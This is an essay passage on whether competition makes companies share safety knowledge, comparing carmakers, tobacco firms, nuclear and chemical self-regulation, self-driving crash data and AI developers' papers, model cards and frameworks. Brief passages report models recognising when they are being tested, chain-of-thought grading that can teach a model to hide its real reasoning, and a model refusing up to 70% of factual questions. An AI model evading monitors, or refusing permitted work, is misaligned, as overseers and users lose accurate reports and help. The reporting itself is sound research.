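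States and cities sued as well. They claimed that, starting with the 1960 model year, the companies could have fitted cars with a valve that returns leaking engine gases to the cylinders. The valve arrived in California with the 1961 models and in the rest of the country with the 1963 models. For a more complete version of the same control, they alleged a delay of about seven years outside California. But they conceded that their case did not depend on proving any specific delay in development. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay, but dismissed the claims because antitrust law exists to restore competition and courts cannot use it to order anyone to clean the air.

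The judge called the results of the joint research "less than spectacular". He also gave some credence to the theory that industry works hard on such problems only when the government makes it profitable. If that theory is right, the agreement alone doesn't explain the poor results. Few customers would have rewarded a carmaker for acting on its own, because a driver who pays for a cleaner car still breathes everyone else's exhaust. By 1973 the plaintiffs' own lawyers said that the carmakers were "competing like crazy", but the strict exhaust limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970 may have done more than the settlement to bring this about.

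The settlement prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The government had objected to a pact that combined sharing with secrecy. Stopping the sharing made sense if rivalry was the best way to get cleaner cars, but it would be a poor model for AI, where one company's method for preventing a disaster may do the most good when another company uses it.

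### Clean exhaust up to the legal limit

Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by spraying a liquid called AdBlue into it. Using more AdBlue removes more nitrogen oxides but empties the tank sooner, and drivers dislike refilling it. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car would travel between refills. A letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) describes how they also exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption.

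Those numbers limit how clean the exhaust can be. Suppose the companies settle on a 16-litre tank that must last 16,000 kilometres. Each car can then use an average of one litre per thousand kilometres, even if two litres would clean the exhaust much better. The companies can agree to this limit without mentioning pollution. The Commission, quoted by DieselNet, said the companies "removed the uncertainty" about whether a rival would clean its exhaust more than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said that they had the technology to exceed the legal requirement and that the pact denied buyers the chance to choose a less polluting car, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

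The Commission learned of the agreement because Daimler confessed. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million (Euronews, *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding*, 2021). Daimler avoided its entire fine of roughly €727 million (Reed Smith, *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers*, 2021). The Commission cut Volkswagen's fine by 45% for cooperating, and reduced every fine by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel of this kind. Even with a confession, the decision came almost seven years after the conduct ended.

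Immunity gives a company a reason to confess only if it has colluded with others. A sole AI company could decide to do no more than the law required without making an agreement or breaking any cartel rule, and there would be no rival who could confess. Only its own staff could reveal that it had left an available safeguard unused.

The case provides little evidence of how much dirtier the air became. The Commission found that the conduct was by its nature capable of limiting technical development, which is enough to establish a breach of EU law. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that the Commission did not determine whether the cars met the legal standard or did better. Competition had hardly made German diesels clean either, since Volkswagen was fitting its test-cheating devices during the same years.

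The companies also cooperated in eight other ways that the European Commission's competition department saw no reason to pursue. Six of them show roughly how far the companies could cooperate without the department taking action.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department left it alone |
|---|---|
| Standardised the neck of the AdBlue tank | Drivers can refill from any bottle or pump |
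| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could set stricter ones |
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company adjusted it separately for each model |
| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each company could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Discussed a refilling network | They shared demand data only in anonymous totals |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation |

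Competitors could agree on a minimum but not on a maximum. Most proposals for AI companies to share safety tests resemble the entries in the left-hand column, while a shared limit on how capable a model may be seems closer to the carmakers' agreement on tank size. The comparison is imperfect, because the carmakers' limit made their products dirtier, whereas a limit on AI capabilities is meant to make the products safer. Clubic cited the carmakers' case in 2026 when it reported antitrust lawyers' warnings about the AI slowdown.

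### The tar derby

People who think competition spreads information about danger often cite American cigarette makers in the 1950s. The economist John Calfee described the history in a 1985 paper for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates American advertising. In 1949 three companies sold 79% of the country's cigarettes, and each relied mainly on one brand. In 1950 and 1952, careful studies found that lung cancer patients were disproportionately smokers, and in 1953 researchers showed that tar from smoke could cause cancer in laboratory animals.

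Lorillard, one of the smaller cigarette companies, introduced Kent, a filter cigarette that delivered much less tar and nicotine than the leading brands. Lorillard promised "real health protection". By the end of 1954, all six major companies sold filter cigarettes. Philip Morris claimed that its brand took the fear out of smoking. Between 1950 and 1955, the combined market share of the five leading regular-sized brands fell from over 90% to 50%.

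Calfee (1997) argues in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* that competition among cigarette companies routinely put health information into advertisements, even when it badly damaged the industry as a whole. A small company had good reason to do this because it lost only a little when people smoked less but gained a lot when worried smokers switched to its brands. The two largest companies, with 59% of the market in 1952, avoided advertising that appealed to fear, according to Econlib's *Jack Calfee RIP* (2011). Brown & Williamson, which concentrated on filter brands, was the only company whose sales grew in 1954.

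Some evidence suggests that the advertisements harmed the industry. Cigarette consumption per person fell more in 1953 and 1954 than ever before, and *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (Solow, 2001) attributes part of the fall to the advertising. But newspapers and magazines were reporting the cancer studies at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the advertising contributed.

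Writers disagree about who ended the health advertising. The usual explanation is that the FTC did, by publishing rules in 1955 against references to the throat, lungs and other parts of the body. Solow studied industry documents and the content of the advertisements and concluded that the tobacco companies had colluded to stop. If he is right, this was another agreement among rivals, this time to keep quiet about health, and it came to light through his research more than forty years later. A company can gain by frightening its rivals' customers but can also be hurt when its rivals do the same, so all of them may eventually prefer to say nothing.

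The truce ended when medical experts began to say that less tar would mean less lung cancer, and the companies competed to advertise falling tar levels in what became known as the tar derby. Tar and nicotine fell by nearly 40% between the middle of 1957 and the end of 1959, according to CNNMoney's *Joe Camel* (1997). Calfee estimated that this period accounted for about half of all the improvement in cigarettes since 1957. In 1960 the FTC decided that a claim about tar was implicitly a claim about health and needed support from studies of illness in smokers. The companies stopped making the claims and, according to Calfee, stopped researching safer designs. Calfee's *What Can We Learn from the Informational Content of Cigarette Advertising?* quotes a trade paper that was pleased to see advertisers return to scenes of beaches and ski slopes.

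The reply is that the claims misled people. The National Cancer Institute notes in its history of tar ratings that the companies had no standard way to measure tar, so smokers could not compare figures across brands. In a later volume, the National Cancer Institute (2001) reports that spending on cigarette advertising nearly tripled from 1952 to 1959, largely to persuade people to switch to filter brands that they presumed were safer. Frightened smokers could switch brands instead of quitting.

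Lower ratings also overstated the benefit of light cigarettes. Reason's *More Co-Conspirators in the Light Cigarette 'Fraud'* defends Calfee's general view but concedes that smokers of light cigarettes take in more nicotine than the official figures suggest, though still less than they would from regular ones. Companies had competed to lower their ratings, which fell faster than smokers' exposure. The same could happen when AI companies compete on safety scores, if a model can be trained to do well on the test without becoming much safer in use.

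Regulation was no more reliable, and a rule based on current knowledge can weaken the reward for safety work. In cases that ended between 1950 and 1952, the FTC prohibited several companies from claiming that their cigarettes contained less tar or nicotine, because it had decided that a meaningful reduction was technically impossible. Calfee points out that a company with a good new filter would have had to ask the FTC to change its order, a long public process that would have warned every rival.

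Competition did not get the tobacco companies to publish what they knew about their own products. For years they paid for laboratory research on smoking and health and kept it secret. They advertised comparisons that favoured their own brands but hid findings that counted against cigarettes in general. Business Week reported in 1953 that each company feared any statement about lung cancer would only connect the disease with its own brand.

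Companies that didn't sell cigarettes could warn about them without hurting their own sales. In the 1920s, after Lucky Strike told people to reach for a cigarette instead of a sweet, candy makers ran advertisements warning that cigarettes inflame the tonsils and poison every organ with nicotine. This suggests that people who want to know about the dangers common to all advanced AI would do better to ask those who don't sell it.

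### Two industries that tried to inspect themselves

In the nuclear and chemical industries, companies cooperated with the stated aim of raising safety. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 convinced American nuclear operators that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the operators' position well.

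INPO's inspection teams include engineers borrowed from other operators. The teams grade each plant, and chief executives hear how their plants compare at a private meeting with their peers. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO's criticism achieved little for years. Then in 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO pressed the company's board to change its top management, and senior executives left. INPO's influence depended a good deal on the regulator's power to close plants.

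INPO made it harder for an operator to leave safety to the others, because the others could see which companies were neglecting a plant and penalise them. But sharing was also easier for operators than it is for AI companies, because most operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. Telling another operator about a faulty valve did not lose them sales. This is good evidence that firms share safety knowledge more freely when rivals cannot use it against them, but not that they publish it, since INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which lets operators be frank.

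The chemical industry had a similar reason to act. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and communication with neighbours. In its first decade the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that broke the codes.

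Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a 2000 study, using the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than other chemical companies, and there were signs that they reduced it more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Emissions are only one part of safety, so members may have improved in ways the reports did not record.

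In both the nuclear and chemical industries, one firm's accident could hurt every firm, but this shared danger was not enough to make cooperation work. The nuclear operators also had inspections and penalties, backed by a powerful regulator. They were far fewer than the chemical companies and ran similar plants, which made it easier to judge who was falling behind. The small group of leading AI companies is closer to the nuclear operators in that respect. But a safety pact among them would still resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program if nobody could inspect their work or punish a breach.

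### Crash data as a trade secret

Self-driving cars offer a closer comparison, because the companies train AI systems, compete to be first and need the public's trust. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work on self-driving car safety at twelve organisations. The interviews, held in 2023, asked why companies so seldom share records of crashes and near-crashes.

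All the interviewees thought sharing would help. One complained that cars from many companies drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. The interviewees did not think privacy or the volume of data was the main obstacle, since their companies already blur faces and know how to reduce large datasets. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing.

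The main obstacle to sharing crash data was what competitors could learn from it. A company's collection of dangerous moments shows which situations it considers dangerous, and interviewees said that identifying these often takes more time and money than solving them. One team realized it could find serious collisions with cyclists by searching its recordings for a person lying on the ground. A rival given the resulting data would benefit from that idea without having to think of it. Crash data can also reveal sensors that the company has not released, the structure of its AI models and the conditions in which its cars still fail. It may also show who was legally to blame.

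Collecting this knowledge is expensive. One company employed 600 or 700 people in the United States to label its data. Another interviewee told Sandhaus and colleagues that the company that finds the solutions first will also reach the market first. This is an unusually clear example of proprietary cost. The advantage of being first seems to have led companies both to spend more on safety research and to keep the results to themselves.

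It also led to a lot of duplicated work. No interviewee reported using outside crash data to design a car. Interviewees used public datasets for other purposes, such as training staff, comparing algorithms or getting attention for their work. The data that companies share mostly shows ordinary driving. Academic researchers have reconstructed crashes from police reports or invented them in simulations, and volunteers have compiled their own lists of deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot.

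Twelve people recruited through professional contacts cannot represent an industry, and most of them were engineers and researchers who don't decide what their companies publish. Still, they had no obvious reason to invent a commercial motive that makes their employers look selfish. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, which cites the study, points out that self-driving car companies must show their cars are safe before deploying them, while developers of language models face no such test. Safety knowledge is therefore probably worth more to a self-driving car company, and the incentive to hoard it may be stronger.

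The law requires some disclosure. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It publishes much of what they send, but a company can ask it to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information. The older official forms that Sandhaus and colleagues examined give only a rough account of each incident, without the detailed record of movements that an engineer would need to prevent the next one. The researchers found that companies share little beyond what such rules require.

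They suggest that companies could contribute dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing the software that handles them. Every company could then test its cars on situations that a competitor's cars had failed to handle. Universities could hold the data as intermediaries. Carmakers have shared a safety invention before, when Volvo let other companies use the three-point seat belt developed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, although a seat belt, unlike a library of near-crashes, is easy to copy once someone has seen it.

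Someone also has to check mandatory reports. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and in November 2024 the company admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The following month, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business.

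Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in papers from 2023. In September 2024 it opened a public web page with such figures, and it kept updating the page in 2025, after its main American rival, Cruise, had left the market. If Waymo had published safety results mainly to look better than Cruise, it should have published less once Cruise was gone.

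This is a weak test of what a monopolist would do, because Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were preparing competing services. Waymo also wanted permission to operate in more cities, where officials and residents would compare its cars with human drivers even if no other taxi company existed, and outsiders could check some of its claims against the federal crash reports. Waymo had several reasons to keep publishing its crash rates, but none required it to share the labelled collections of near-crashes that the interviewees considered so valuable.

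## What AI companies published as competition grew

In 2017, before either sold a chatbot, OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI systems from human judgments of their behaviour. The method began as safety research and later helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the two companies began competing for customers, and Anthropic, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies soon joined them. The companies published more safety papers in 2025 than in 2023, but three of them wrote nearly all the papers. Over the same period, some companies released models without a timely safety report, and several weakened their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous.

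### Counting safety papers

The newest count of safety papers is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices. The count includes papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from people who misuse AI or from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. It leaves out system cards and papers about hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence.

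| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The total number of papers nearly doubled in 2024 and hardly changed in 2025. Excluding Anthropic's papers, it fell from 29 in 2024 to 21 in 2025. At the pace of early 2026, the companies would publish about 58 papers that year, more than in any previous year. Part of that increase may come from a change in who compiled the list. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled it up to July 2025, and the institute's staff then extended it.

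Anthropic's growth fits the argument that rivalry encourages publication, since a company that presents itself as careful has the most to gain when outsiders compare companies. But its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and might have published just as much without competitors. The four companies with no papers fit the argument less well, because they face the same rivals as Anthropic and a safety paper would have made any of them stand out. The cigarette companies that advertised on health were the smaller ones, whereas the three leading AI companies wrote 114 of the 127 papers. Research on extreme risks takes staff and computing power, which may explain why a small company publishes none, but xAI had billions of dollars to spend.

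The companies' workforces also grew much faster than their output of papers. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and several thousand by 2025, yet it published fewer safety papers in 2025 than in 2024. A count of papers can't show whether the new employees did safety work that never became a paper or worked on products.

An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and July 2024. It defined safety research differently from the table above, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into one series. Its first version also had to be corrected because faulty code had missed some relevant papers. Small choices about what to include can evidently change these totals a good deal.

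### What the papers are about

Delaney and colleagues sorted the 80 papers by topic. Of these, 39% were on better ways of using human feedback in training, 24% on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), 13% on making models behave well in unusual situations, and 11% on tests for dangerous capabilities. The three companies had published only one paper on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. The companies had published none on risks from several AI systems interacting or on controlling a model that its developer does not trust.

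Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives that might explain this pattern: reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback serves all three, because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. The largest topic is therefore safety work that improves the product, as one would expect from Zuckerberg's argument. Interpretability research has less obvious commercial value, but companies can publish it without much risk. Some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep private, because criminals could use it to defeat a model's safeguards. Each topic's share of published research may therefore differ from its share of the research that companies do.

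Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design. But by 2026 the companies were paying more attention to model organisms. Anthropic was funding outside researchers to work on them, and according to the Future of Life Institute, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mentoring newcomers on the topic. Delaney and colleagues had left the values of employees and leaders out of their analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. Since the commercial reasons to study model organisms were weak, the growth of this research suggests that those values mattered.

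*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader count that includes work on bias, privacy and reliability. It compares papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', after adjusting for how many of each paper's authors worked there. Commercial competition therefore doesn't seem to have pushed the companies' share below that of universities, which don't sell AI models. The comparison is rough, because a company needs reliable products whatever it thinks about safety, and it can study its own models far more closely than a university can.

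The companies neglected what happens after people start using their products. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% at the universities. The adjusted totals included nine company papers on medical uses and six on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. None of those six, and none of the universities' 16, dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. (Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed some.)

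One explanation from Strauss and colleagues is that companies do not want to publicize harms that people could sue them over. Another is that many safety researchers care most about the risk of human extinction, and so study the model itself more than its everyday use. A monopolist would still have to worry about lawsuits, and its researchers could still care most about extinction, so the end of the race would probably leave this gap as it is.

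Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that the companies published less AI research overall in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They mention competitive secrecy and the company's shift from pure research to building its Gemini models as possible reasons. In the Future of Life Institute's count, Google DeepMind's safety papers fell only from 13 to 11 that year. If both counts are roughly right, the company's safety publications fell less steeply than its publications overall. The theory of proprietary cost would predict this if rivals can do less with a safety finding than with a new way to make models more capable.

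### Transparency scores

In October 2023 researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere began to score companies on how much they reveal about their main AI models. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, said then that the companies were becoming less transparent (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2023). The index has 100 questions on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use, and a company gets a point for each satisfactory answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of all three editions.

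| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Questions | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The original 100 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The same 100 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other 6 |

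Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from asking companies for information. Companies had to submit a report to take part, and on average each revealed something new on about 17 questions. The eight companies in both of the first two editions gained 19 points on average, although OpenAI gained only one. This is encouraging for anyone who wants more disclosure, because a few academics with a public ranking and no legal power got companies to reveal a good deal within months. It also fits the argument that companies respond to being compared.

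It is hard to tell whether companies lost the progress they made in 2024, as Wan and colleagues infer from the lower average in 2025, because only nine questions stayed the same and some of the others became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that disclosed as much as before could have lost many points.

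The drop in participation is better evidence that companies became less open. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted sent reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 edition but not for the next one. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI went from the two most transparent in 2023 to the two least transparent in 2025.

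The 2025 answers also show that companies, like Milgrom's salesman, lead with their most favourable facts. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested its risks before release and published the results alongside the model. Only three companies published evidence that their safeguards worked, and only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues explain that good capability scores help to sell a model, while a report on its risks could help someone sue.

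Business customers seem to get more disclosure from AI companies than consumers do. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a service on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask how the developer trained and tested the model. It also has staff who can understand the answer. The scores are good evidence for the view that informed customers reward disclosure, though four companies are a small sample and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

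But the three highest scorers were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell AI to businesses and are not among the leaders in the race to AGI. They compete for customers who compare them, but they don't expect an enormous prize for reaching AGI first. Among the companies that do expect such a prize, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and xAI tied for the lowest score. Wan and colleagues think the four in the middle want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one. If disclosure comes from ordinary competition for customers, it could continue during a slowdown that kept the companies in business.

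For the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers more than disclosure, seven outside experts read evidence about each company and grade it in six areas. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

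Each of the three leading companies got its best grade for sharing information and its worst for preparing to control systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic, for example, got a B+ and a D+. So in the panel's judgment, these companies are better at telling the public about safety than at preparing for the most serious dangers. The grades depend on the institute's own views, though. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, and when it grades information sharing, it gives companies credit for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. A company that disagrees with the statement could therefore lose marks even if it shares all its test results.

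### System cards, late and on time

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 shows how rivalry affects some kinds of information more than others. OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, training data or training method, which a rival could have copied, and gave "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. The same report included a long system card with test results that were of little use to a rival, describing how testers had got early versions of the model to give dangerous advice.

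By 2025 a major developer normally published a card with each important model, but several missed their chance to do so on time:

- OpenAI launched its research assistant, deep research, on 2 February and published the system card more than three weeks later.
- Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March, calling it experimental, and published a short model card three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on important new models.
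- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, on the ground that the model was not at the frontier of what AI could do.
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a card and published one on 20 August.

A company that publishes a model card late may still have tested the model before release. Google said it had done so with Gemini, and the report may just not have been finished when the product was ready. But customers choose a model in its first weeks, and outsiders can't object to a release based on results they haven't seen. If the companies had been less concerned about their rivals' launch dates, they could have waited a few weeks for the reports. The late cards are therefore some of the more direct evidence that hurry reduces publication, although outsiders can't rule out disorganisation.

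The response to Grok 4 is evidence that competition can also lead companies to publish. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing the model without a safety report, and xAI published one six weeks later. The rivals' employees noticed the omission quickly because they knew what such a report should contain. But new European duties for developers of general-purpose AI had taken effect on 2 August, before the report appeared, and xAI had just signed the safety part of the code of practice that explains how to meet them. Either the criticism or the law could have prompted the report.

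More recent cards contain more awkward material. OpenAI now reports how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought. In one update, it disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought while training some of the models it released. Grading can teach a model to write acceptable reasoning instead of its real reasoning. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the accident was limited, that it had fixed the problem, and that it had found no clear evidence of harm to monitoring. No customer would have discovered the mistake, so fear of being caught does not explain the disclosure well. The disclosure also warned other developers, who could easily make the same mistake.

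A detailed card can still leave readers unsure whether a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Astra, an extreme example, recognised about half of its tests. Readers can therefore learn less from each result even when companies publish more pages of results each year.

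### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks have publication dates, which makes them a good way to check whether rivals copy one another, as Anthropic predicts in its "race to the top" argument. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company sorted models into levels of danger, set out the precautions each level required, and promised to pause if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to make them safe.

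| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 27 October 2023 | The British government, preparing for its summit at Bletchley Park, publishes safety policies that it had asked leading companies to supply |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
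| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise governments that they will publish frameworks before the next summit |
| February 2025 | Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI publish frameworks or drafts around the time of that summit, in Paris |

Companies that published later frameworks copied the structure of Anthropic's more than its contents. OpenAI rated models from low to critical risk in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" that would trigger precautions. Each company set its own thresholds and chose somewhat different dangers to cover.

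OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's. This is the most likely case of a company directly copying a rival, but there are other explanations. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR, had helped Anthropic with its policy and was urging other developers to adopt similar ones. The British government had also just asked companies how they would scale up responsibly. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul promise, and four more companies published theirs around the promise's deadline. The dates suggest that most of the later companies were responding to governments.

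Anthropic still deserves some of the credit. Once it had written a safety framework, governments found it easier to ask other companies for one, and those companies could hardly say it was impossible. A sole AI company could help officials in the same way, but the officials would have only that company's framework to work from.

The companies later also copied one another in weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions of four frameworks and found that the promises to stop had become weaker in all of them.

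| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It "would put on hold" development or deployment if safeguards were not ready (2024) | A pause became optional in the second version and disappeared from the third |
| OpenAI | It would deploy only models with medium risk or less after safeguards (2023) | It would halt development at the critical level until it had specified safeguards, but might relax its requirements if a rival released a risky model without comparable safeguards (2025) |
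| Anthropic | It would pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind (2023) | It would delay as needed, unless it no longer believed it had a significant lead (2026) |
| Meta | It would stop development at the critical level and not release a high-risk model | It would develop or deploy the model with safeguards |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI weakened their promises in 2025, and Anthropic, which had made the first one, followed in February 2026. This order is consistent with each company finding its promise harder to keep once its rivals had loosened theirs. Anthropic argued openly that because the total danger depends on several developers, it could be counterproductive for one company to take strict precautions regardless of what the others did. The reviewers on the institute's panel called this moving the goalposts. Anthropic's reasoning matches that of the firms in Bueno de Mesquita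 and colleagues' model, which race because staying out would not save them.

In their newer frameworks, the companies often write more about how they would handle danger, but they promise less restraint. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, now covers manipulation and models that can tell when someone is testing them. The institute links the fuller documents to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

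### When rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, OpenAI's general-purpose models, helped with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack, more readily than Claude did. But o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, behaved at least as well as Claude in most of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Claude was also worse than those models at resisting some attempts to get around its safety training.

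The exercise partly solves the problem Grossman raised about claims that outsiders can't easily check, because a rival has both the expertise and a commercial reason to find faults. A government evaluator could run similar tests on a monopolist's model, but it would be less likely to have built comparable models itself and would have no equally advanced model to compare the results with.

Neither company took a very large risk. They tested models already on sale, and by the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which was not tested. The arrangement also depended on goodwill while the companies were quarrelling. That same summer, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Evidently, companies can cooperate in this way despite commercial hostility. A voluntary slowdown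 would leave both companies able to repeat the exercise and give them more time to test models before release.

### Separating rivalry from everything else

Several other things changed as competition grew between 2022 and 2026. The companies became much larger, so they could afford more researchers. Their models became more dangerous, which gave those researchers more to find. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Governments first asked for safety reports and then began to require some of them. Any of these changes could have increased safety publication even if competition was reducing it, or made an increase caused by competition hard to detect.

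Safety publication may also have increased rivalry. After OpenAI and DeepMind published their method for learning from human feedback, any competitor could use it to make a better chatbot. A chart of safety papers and competition rising together would therefore not show which caused the other.

Comparing companies at a single moment avoids some of these problems, since they all face roughly the same rivals and equally capable models are on the market. But the companies differ by more than rivalry can explain. Anthropic published 46 safety papers from 2023 to May 2026, while xAI, also a US company, published none. Wan and colleagues found a similar spread in transparency scores and concluded that much depends on what each company chooses to prioritise.

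A better test would include the studies that companies did not publish. Suppose a company completed 100 safety studies in a year and published 40 of them. The next year, after a strong rival appeared, it completed 200 and published 60. Its output of papers would have grown by half, but the share of studies it published would have fallen from 40% to 30%. Competition could have led the company to do more research while making it less willing to publish the results, and a count of papers would show only an increase.

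A researcher with a list of a company's completed studies could compare how often it publishes training methods, which rivals can use, with how often it publishes test scores, which are mostly of no use to them. The company's size, the danger of its models and its legal duties affect both rates. If a rival catches up and the company starts to withhold methods but still publishes scores, competition is the most likely reason. If it withholds both equally, the cause is probably something else, such as a shortage of time.

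Such a comparison works best when a rival catches up unexpectedly. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1, a cheap reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best. American companies suddenly had a stronger competitor, while their size and the danger of their own models had not changed. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety the same day, so either event could have caused a general drop in safety publication after January 2025. If only the publication of methods dropped, that would still suggest DeepSeek was the cause, because the order had not treated methods and scores differently in any way that would explain the change.

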